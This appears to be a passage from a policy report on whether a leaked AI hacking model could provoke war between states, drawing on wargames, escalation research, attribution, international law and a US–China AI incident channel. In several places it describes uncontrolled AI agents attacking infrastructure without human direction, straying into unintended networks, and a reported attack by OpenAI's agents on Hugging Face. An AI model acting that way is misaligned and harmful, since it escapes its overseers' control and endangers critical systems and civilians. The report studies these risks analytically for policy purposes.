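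The American team spread its defences widely, so Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, Red Kraken kept attacking ports but also attacked the software and technology companies that connect shippers with their customers. In the third round, it attacked undefended AI logistics software and tried to corrupt the data used to make decisions about cargo.

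None of this would have done much permanent damage. CSIS thinks the strategy was meant to delay American forces while keeping Washington unsure whether China was sending a signal or starting a war. A hacking-capable model could plausibly be used this way without destroying a power grid. But the strategy requires close coordination with a military operation, which a criminal or an uncontrolled agent wouldn't have. If a leaked model happened to disrupt the same ports in the same week, though, the disruption could still look like part of China's plan.

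The published accounts cover defence in much more detail than retaliation. Defense One (2026) reports that members had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse, but reporters left the room before the discussion, and none of the accounts gives an answer. Red Kraken had learned from past Chinese operations, so it was bound to resemble them. The resemblance doesn't show that it can predict what Chinese leaders would do with a much stronger model.

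Some exercises had goals other than studying how states respond. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day session on 27 April 2026 in which 14 security executives considered AI attacks on army networks during a crisis in Asia. In the scenario, the attacks adapted faster than human defenders could react. The army wanted to know which existing products could help, so it learned about defensive tools and gaps in policy rather than the risk of war.

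Some researchers let language models make all the leaders' decisions. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) reports that in a 2026 King's College London study, models playing through international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Singer thinks such studies focus on the wrong danger because no political leader would hand over a nuclear decision or blindly follow an AI's advice about one. He notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep that authority with people, and that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. He is more worried that AI will lead leaders to misjudge one another or leave them too little time to think. Singer's point about delegation is a good reason not to treat the 95 percent as a forecast, but it applies less well to automated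 cyber retaliation, such as the dead hand that Dubber and Lazar describe, because leaders may be more willing to delegate a cyberattack than a nuclear strike.

### How much the exercises can show

Exercises are a good way to find out what information a government would need in a crisis but doesn't have. A player who has to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it soon learns that attribution matters, and a player who wants to shut down a thousand machines has to ask who owns them. The same problems recur in other crises. In seven sessions described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players facing a Chinese campaign of disinformation, hacking and physical attacks also struggled to identify the culprit in time to respond.

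But the designers had decided how much evidence the players would get, so the players' difficulty shows how uncertainty affects a discussion but not how uncertain real investigators would be. The designers also chose the type of disaster. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised losing control of AI because of the potential size of the risk, so the rogue agents in their scenario are not evidence that such agents are likely.

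Players in an exercise about AGI will probably think of a rogue AI sooner than a real committee would after an unexplained attack, so they may be slower to blame China. This bias has probably shrunk since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because officials now have a real example to remember.

Some findings partly reflect the questions the exercises were designed to answer. RAND set out to discover which plans its players wished they had, so it isn't surprising that they wanted more plans. The details are more informative, because a government can check whether it has, for example, a list of which power stations to disconnect first.

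The number of runs is also small. If only half of all possible groups would choose a certain response, four groups in a row would still choose it about one time in 16. In the CSIS game about Russia, six of ten players said the country was at war. Those players weren't a random sample of American experts, and they had just spent the session trying to persuade one another. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of experts who held that view could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

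RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, but they cover five different crises, from Cyber Surprise to energy politics on the Korean peninsula. Combining the games can show which problems recur, but it doesn't provide 26 observations of how a government responds to the same attack.

Most of these exercises also have players on only one side. In RAND's exercises the second half is written in advance, so China never reacts to what the players decide. A committee can recommend sabotage without seeing Chinese officials debate a response. The exercises can therefore show that players are willing to take the first step towards a conflict, but not whether the conflict would grow. Red Kraken did react to its opponents, but only within a game about attacking and defending transport.

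It is hard to say whether real leaders would be more or less aggressive than players. Players do not have to send soldiers to their deaths, which makes it easier to recommend aggressive action, but they do not face the frightened voters or grieving families who might push a real president to act. Real leaders also have more than two hours to decide. The US government took days to explain the outages of November 2026 and months to accuse North Korea of the WannaCry attack.

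Researchers can get stronger evidence from games by running the same crisis many times and changing one condition, as some academics have done with games about nuclear command systems. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks use games this way because real cases are scarce. RAND is considering a version of Robot Insurgency in which players can attribute the attack quickly, and another in which critical infrastructure is better protected. If quick attribution made players less willing to confront China, that would be better evidence for investing in attribution than the players' belief that it would help.

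## Research on whether cyberattacks lead to war

Researchers have studied how governments responded to real cyberattacks, as well as how people respond to invented ones in exercises. No known cyberattack has started a war. Researchers disagree about why, and it is unclear whether the reasons for restraint would still apply after an AI hacking model leaked.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

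The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled a record of known cyber incidents between rival states. In Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, Valeriano draws on incidents from 2001 to 2014 and reports that most got no response. When a state did respond, the incident was usually minor and the response was about as mild.

Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, attribute this restraint to the difficulty of having a cyberattack ready when it is needed. A government that wants to retaliate needs access to a suitable target and, often, a tool made for that particular system. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reached computers around the world but damaged only the centrifuges at Natanz. Tools also go out of date quickly. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said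 in 2019 that they rarely last six months. A government may therefore have nothing ready when a crisis begins, and tensions can ease while it prepares.

Even a successful cyberattack tends to do limited harm. The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies cut off 225,000 customers for several hours. Borghard and Lonergan illustrate a worse outage with Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012. Long outages caused about 50 of the storm's 159 US deaths, and a small bombing raid could easily kill more than 50 people.

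Attacking also has drawbacks for the attacker, because it reveals the tool, which defenders can then block, and may end a spying operation that took years to set up. Physical retaliation for cyberattacks is rarer still. Borghard and Lonergan found two cases, a US drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither target was a state that could respond with similar force.

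A government can gain access to an adversary's systems before a crisis, as Russia apparently did by planting malicious software in American infrastructure. But Borghard and Lonergan argue that defenders may find this access, and that an attacker would struggle to keep replacing lost access through several rounds of retaliation. They see the most danger when the stakes are high and a government wants to escalate but has no suitable cyberattack available, because it may then use conventional weapons.

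The historical record may make a leak look safer than it is. Governments chose to launch most of the recorded attacks, and those that wanted to avoid a war presumably avoided the targets most likely to cause one, so the responses may have been mild partly because the attacks were. A criminal with a stolen model might be less careful, and an AI agent acting without human direction might select targets without any regard to political consequences. The best counterexample is NotPetya, a careless and extremely costly attack that still provoked no armed response.

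Restraint may also depend on the political situation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests that cyber operations may relieve pressure in calm times but add to it in a crisis. Some researchers suggest that hacking lets leaders act without sending troops, even in a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* is cautious about relying on this idea. Leaders who believe this idea may also take more risks. An article in War on the Rocks warns that Russian commanders could persuade Vladimir Putin that disruptive attacks on Western banks or gas terminals were a low-risk way to send a signal, partly because research had found Americans reluctant to retaliate with force.

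### What the public would support

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran survey experiments describing attacks with the same effects but different means, so any difference in the answers would come from the means. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, people were less willing to support retaliation against a cyberattack than against a physical attack that did the same damage.

Other surveys point to limits on this restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that in a survey of 800 people about a crisis, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted an offensive response. In The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave report that support for harsher retaliation rises with the severity of the attack, without a clear threshold. Kreps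 and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that support for retaliatory airstrikes rises greatly when an attack kills people.

The experiment in *Responding to uncertainty* varied when investigators identified a culprit and how sure they were. These two factors affected support for retaliation more than the type of weapon or the damage did. A leaked model would probably make attribution slower and less certain, which may reduce demands for retaliation.

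The surveys are limited evidence because the public doesn't decide whether to go to war, and respondents haven't lost anyone in the attacks they are asked about. Their results are still consistent with the CSIS games, in which most players said the country was at war after attacks that killed people. Governments have shown restraint after past cyberattacks, but those attacks killed hardly anyone, so this is weak evidence of how governments would respond if a leaked model shut down hospitals or poisoned a city's water.

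### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan explains why even a defensive intrusion can frighten the victim. A spy needs hidden, lasting access to a network, and so does someone planning to disable it later. A state may break into a rival's network only to learn about threats to itself, but the rival has good reason to fear an attack and may break into the first state's network in return.

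In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Cunningham examine whether hacking would affect the willingness to use force in a possible crisis between the United States and China. They chose a crisis because any effect should be easiest to see there, while political considerations might hide it in calmer times.

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the most dangerous version. It depends on what he calls entanglement, where the same equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* sets out the mechanism, which has roughly five steps:

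1. A country relies on some of the same satellites, radars and communication links for its conventional and nuclear forces. The United States does this for some of its communications and early warning.
2. During a crisis or a conventional war, a rival breaks into one of these systems. It may only want to follow troop movements, or to check that no nuclear attack is coming.
3. The victim finds the malicious software. It takes time to establish whether the software can only copy data or can also disable the system. Even if it only copies data, someone could use the same flaw to install something worse.
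4. The victim has to consider that the rival is trying to blind its warning system before a nuclear strike, or to stop it from launching its own weapons.
5. The victim disperses its missiles, threatens nuclear war or, in the extreme case, uses a nuclear weapon while it still can.

The fear in the fourth step differs between countries. China and Russia worry that the United States could destroy or disable their nuclear weapons, so they might feel pressure to use them first. The United States is more confident that its weapons would survive, but it might wrongly conclude that Russia was disabling its missile defences shortly before a nuclear launch. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on these systems.

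Two of Acton's variants apply directly to a leaked model. In the first, malware aimed at conventional forces could spread by accident into a nuclear system, and an AI agent that strays from its target could also enter one. In the second, the victim might blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official at the time, the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

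No known case has involved all five steps. Nuclear networks are probably among the best defended, and three Russian experts have argued that Russia's isolated command systems are probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. But another influential Russian scholar said cyber weapons are probably the most dangerous new non-nuclear threat to nuclear forces. Acton himself thinks a hacker could at most delay a launch, because countries keep backup systems. He also accepts that a government unsure who was responsible might respond less forcefully.

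The Lonergans are generally sceptical that cyberattacks lead to escalation, but *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* accepts that threats to nuclear command could cause inadvertent escalation under a narrow set of conditions. The two sides of the debate therefore disagree mainly about ordinary targets, such as companies and power grids.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame to test whether weaknesses in nuclear command systems would make leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

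The researchers randomly gave the teams different information about cyber weaknesses. Some learned that they could probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, at least for a while. Some learned that the enemy could do this to them. Others learned both or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Hacked the enemy's nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
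|---|---|---|---|
| Could hack the enemy, own system safe | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Each side could hack the other | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the enemy could hack | 28% | No such ability provided | 0% |
| Neither side could hack | 28% | No such ability provided | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had the ability to hack the enemy. If about nine teams used them and the ability made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the sample with that ability is about 1 in 500. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is less reliable because it is based on only a few teams.

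Teams that knew only that they were vulnerable became more cautious, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work. Teams that could hack the enemy tended to be overconfident. The researchers had described the vulnerability and the ability to hack in nearly identical terms, with the same warnings about uncertainty, but players were more certain of the ability. In the second crisis, a little over 30 percent of the teams that couldn't hack the enemy's nuclear command still included such an attack in their plans.

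Many teams combined hacking with air or naval strikes on the enemy's nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams whose second plan described an attempt to disable those weapons, 39 intended to hack the command system. Some vulnerable teams decided to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that hackers could not prevent retaliation. These measures also made it easier to fire the weapons by mistake.

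The game had no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately described a hacking tool more effective than a real one is likely to be. Only 15 percent of players called themselves cyber experts, and 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts. The game's percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for a real crisis, but the comparison between groups is informative.

### Nuclear deterrence after Mythos

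The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that people across government and industry regarded Claude Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon. That raises the question of whether such a model could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing the other could retaliate.

There is little evidence that an AI hacking model could break into a nuclear command network. None of the published tests involves one, and a model that finds flaws in common software may be of little use against an isolated system built from unusual parts. Acton's argument does not depend on whether the model could break in, however. A government that thinks it couldn't detect a sophisticated attack may suspect one without any evidence, or mistake an old component's failure for sabotage. If Chinese officials believe that the United States has a model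 that can break into anything, they may become more suspicious in a crisis.

The danger of a leak therefore depends on who gets the model. The wargame suggests that the most dangerous situation is when only one side thinks it can disable the other's weapons. A theft that gave China the American model could make this ability less one-sided. In the wargame, teams used nuclear weapons less often when each side could hack the other than when they had a one-sided advantage, but more often than teams that couldn't hack at all. A theft by a third country would be worse, because neither rival would know that a new attacker could imitate the other.

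### How investigators find out who was responsible

Investigators can rarely identify an attacker from a single piece of evidence, so they combine several kinds. When many groups run the same leaked model, some kinds become more useful and others less.

| Evidence | What it can show | If many groups run the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, accounts and payments | Who rented or controlled the machines | Still useful, but hijacked servers lead to innocent owners |
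| Code and methods | Resemblance to a known group's earlier attacks | Much weaker, because different groups' attacks may look alike |
| Working hours, language and typing mistakes | The attackers' time zone and native language | Much weaker, because a model can work all day and write in many languages |
| Choice of targets | Who would want the data or the damage | Useful if a person chose the targets |
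| Intercepted messages, informants, access to the attacker's own network | Who gave the order | Still strong, but there may have been no order |

Attackers could mislead investigators long before AI. In 2018, malicious software called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers noticed that these didn't match the rest of the code, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A model that can rewrite its tools for each attack could make such inconsistencies rarer.

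The best evidence of who carried out a cyberattack often comes from intelligence agencies that were already watching the attacker. They could still do this after an AI hacking model leaked, though such surveillance helps the United States much more than it helps a small country. But an agency may refuse to publish what it knows, because doing so would reveal how it found out. A rival government can then dismiss the accusation as unproven.

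Attribution usually improves with time, but a crisis may not allow enough time. It is hard to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to justify retaliation, according to commentary in War on the Rocks. A state that finds an intruder in its military networks during a confrontation may assume that its opponent is responsible, as the United States did in 1998.

Blagden (2020) discusses the common worry that a victim can't deter an attacker it can't identify. The problem is smaller when a state uses an attack to demand something, because the state has to reveal itself to get what it wants. An uncontrolled AI agent makes no demands, and criminals may demand only money. If a power grid fails and nobody makes a demand, the victim lacks one of its better clues to who attacked it.

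### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

The United Nations Charter generally forbids states to use force against one another but allows self-defence after an "armed attack". In a 1986 case about American involvement in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. Many governments and legal experts apply the same test to hacking. A cyberattack that kills many people or wrecks a power station would probably qualify, but spying would not. Experts disagree about attacks that cause enormous economic harm without physical damage, such as one that crashes a stock market.

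In 2014 NATO's members declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. They set no precise threshold and said they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that several smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. This could apply if attackers used a leaked model to do minor harm to many companies, but only if the allies could trace the attacks to the same source. Article 5 lets each member decide what help to give, so invoking it doesn't automatically mean war.

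In 2022 Albania, a NATO member, blamed Iran for a cyberattack that disrupted its government's online services. Albania's prime minister considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Albania was certain enough of Iran's responsibility to cut diplomatic relations and expel Iranian diplomats, so doubt about who did it probably does not explain his decision. The damage was well below the level that most lawyers would call an armed attack.

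A state is responsible for hacking by its own agencies and by groups that act on its instructions or under its control. It isn't normally responsible for attacks by criminals it tolerates, but it has a general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another country. UN members have endorsed a version of this duty for cyberspace as a voluntary norm, but governments disagree about whether the duty is legally binding there.

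The international rules on when a state may use force are hard to apply to a leaked model. If thieves steal a model from a careless American company and use it against Brazil, Brazil would struggle to show that the United States had attacked it. Its case would be stronger if the US government knew that the model was running in an American data centre and did nothing. Some governments claim a right to use force in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory, but others reject this. The claim would be especially dangerous if the computers running the model belonged to an innocent company that had been hacked.

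Legal thresholds probably affect how governments justify retaliation more than whether they want to retaliate. Allies are more likely to insist on a legal justification, so the law may do more to restrain a country that needs their support than one that can act alone.

### Speed, volume and control

In *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026), Bahrami, Chang and colleagues argue that cyberattacks have been weak instruments of war because they depend on small teams of people, who are slow to find targets, write tools and replace the tools that defenders discover. The researchers think AI can remove these limits, so that cyberattacks could have effects comparable to bombing.

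The researcher Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. A faster attack, for example, tends to be less damaging or harder to direct. Bahrami and colleagues build on this argument and expect AI to ease the trade-off. They propose comparing how quickly an attacker can do damage with how quickly the victim can repair it. If a model disabled four electricity substations a day and engineers restored three (invented figures), 30 would be out of service after a month, even though no single outage was permanent.

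Borghard and Lonergan's argument relies on the temporary effects of cyberattacks and the pauses between them. If a model can find a new way into a target within hours, those pauses shrink, which is the most direct challenge to their argument.

Defenders can also use AI to find intruders and restore systems, so AI may not widen the gap between damage and repair. After the first few substations failed, engineers would also disconnect others or run them by hand. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine did limited damage at the start of the 2022 invasion, and that Ukraine recovered quickly. Past cyberattacks that helped on the battlefield came from states much stronger than their targets and supported other forces. Caracas, for instance, briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela. The claim that AI will let cyberattacks decide a war between equals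 is still a prediction.

A leaked model may make attacks faster without making them easier to control. More people can launch attacks, but the state that built the model can't choose the targets or call a truce. This makes the model a poor tool for forcing concessions. It could still cause an accidental crisis, especially if an attack spreads to a hospital or military network that the attacker didn't mean to hit.

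A large number of attacks might make governments less likely to treat each one as a hostile act. If criminals everywhere use the same model, officials may start to see intrusions as a policing problem. The opposite could happen in a crisis, because a minister who receives reports of 50 intrusions in one day may think they are coordinated.

### A rival's lead as a reason for sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang consider a different route to conflict. They think the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, might dominate everyone else. It might also lose control of the system and endanger itself and other countries. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, so they would have a reason to sabotage the project before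 it was finished.

A rival could begin by spying on the AI project and secretly hacking it, then damage its electricity supply or cooling, and finally bomb its buildings. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the mutual destruction that deters nuclear war. They hope each country will hold back from trying to dominate because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. To reduce the danger of escalation, they recommend building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

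The theory doesn't clearly explain how a government would know when to act, since satellite images can reveal a missile silo but not whether a model has become dangerous. Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise had the same problem with LING MAO, and many wanted to sabotage it anyway.

Sabotage might also achieve too little to be worth the risk. A company can restart training from a saved copy or move work to another data centre. Even in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, early American sabotage does little to slow Chinese AI research. Bombing would do more damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centre may not be believable, and a government that carried out the threat could start the war it was trying to prevent.

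A public leak would remove much of the reason to attack the original data centre, because destroying it wouldn't delete the copies. But the leak could still lead each side to attack the computers the other would need to run those copies or train a better model.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun building a way to tell each other about AI accidents. At their first official talks on AI, in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. In spring 2026, alarm about Claude Mythos in both capitals revived the idea of an emergency channel.

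*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the agreement that followed Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise regular talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese statement uses "AI".

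Before the summit, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US and Chinese officials had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. These are the dangers most relevant to a leak. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as expecting the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also said the channel between them would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents.

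EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He also called some Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. There is no public confirmation that the channel is operating.

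In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning through the channel. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would avoid large numbers of minor warnings, but it could exclude an intrusion into a military network that did no damage but looked like preparation for war.

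Governments can use a channel to share only what they know, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The theft of a hacking-capable model would be harder to report. If American officials discovered such a theft, a prompt warning could help China recognise attacks by criminals or a third country. But China would also be a leading suspect, so the officials would have to decide whether to tell the possible thief that they had noticed.
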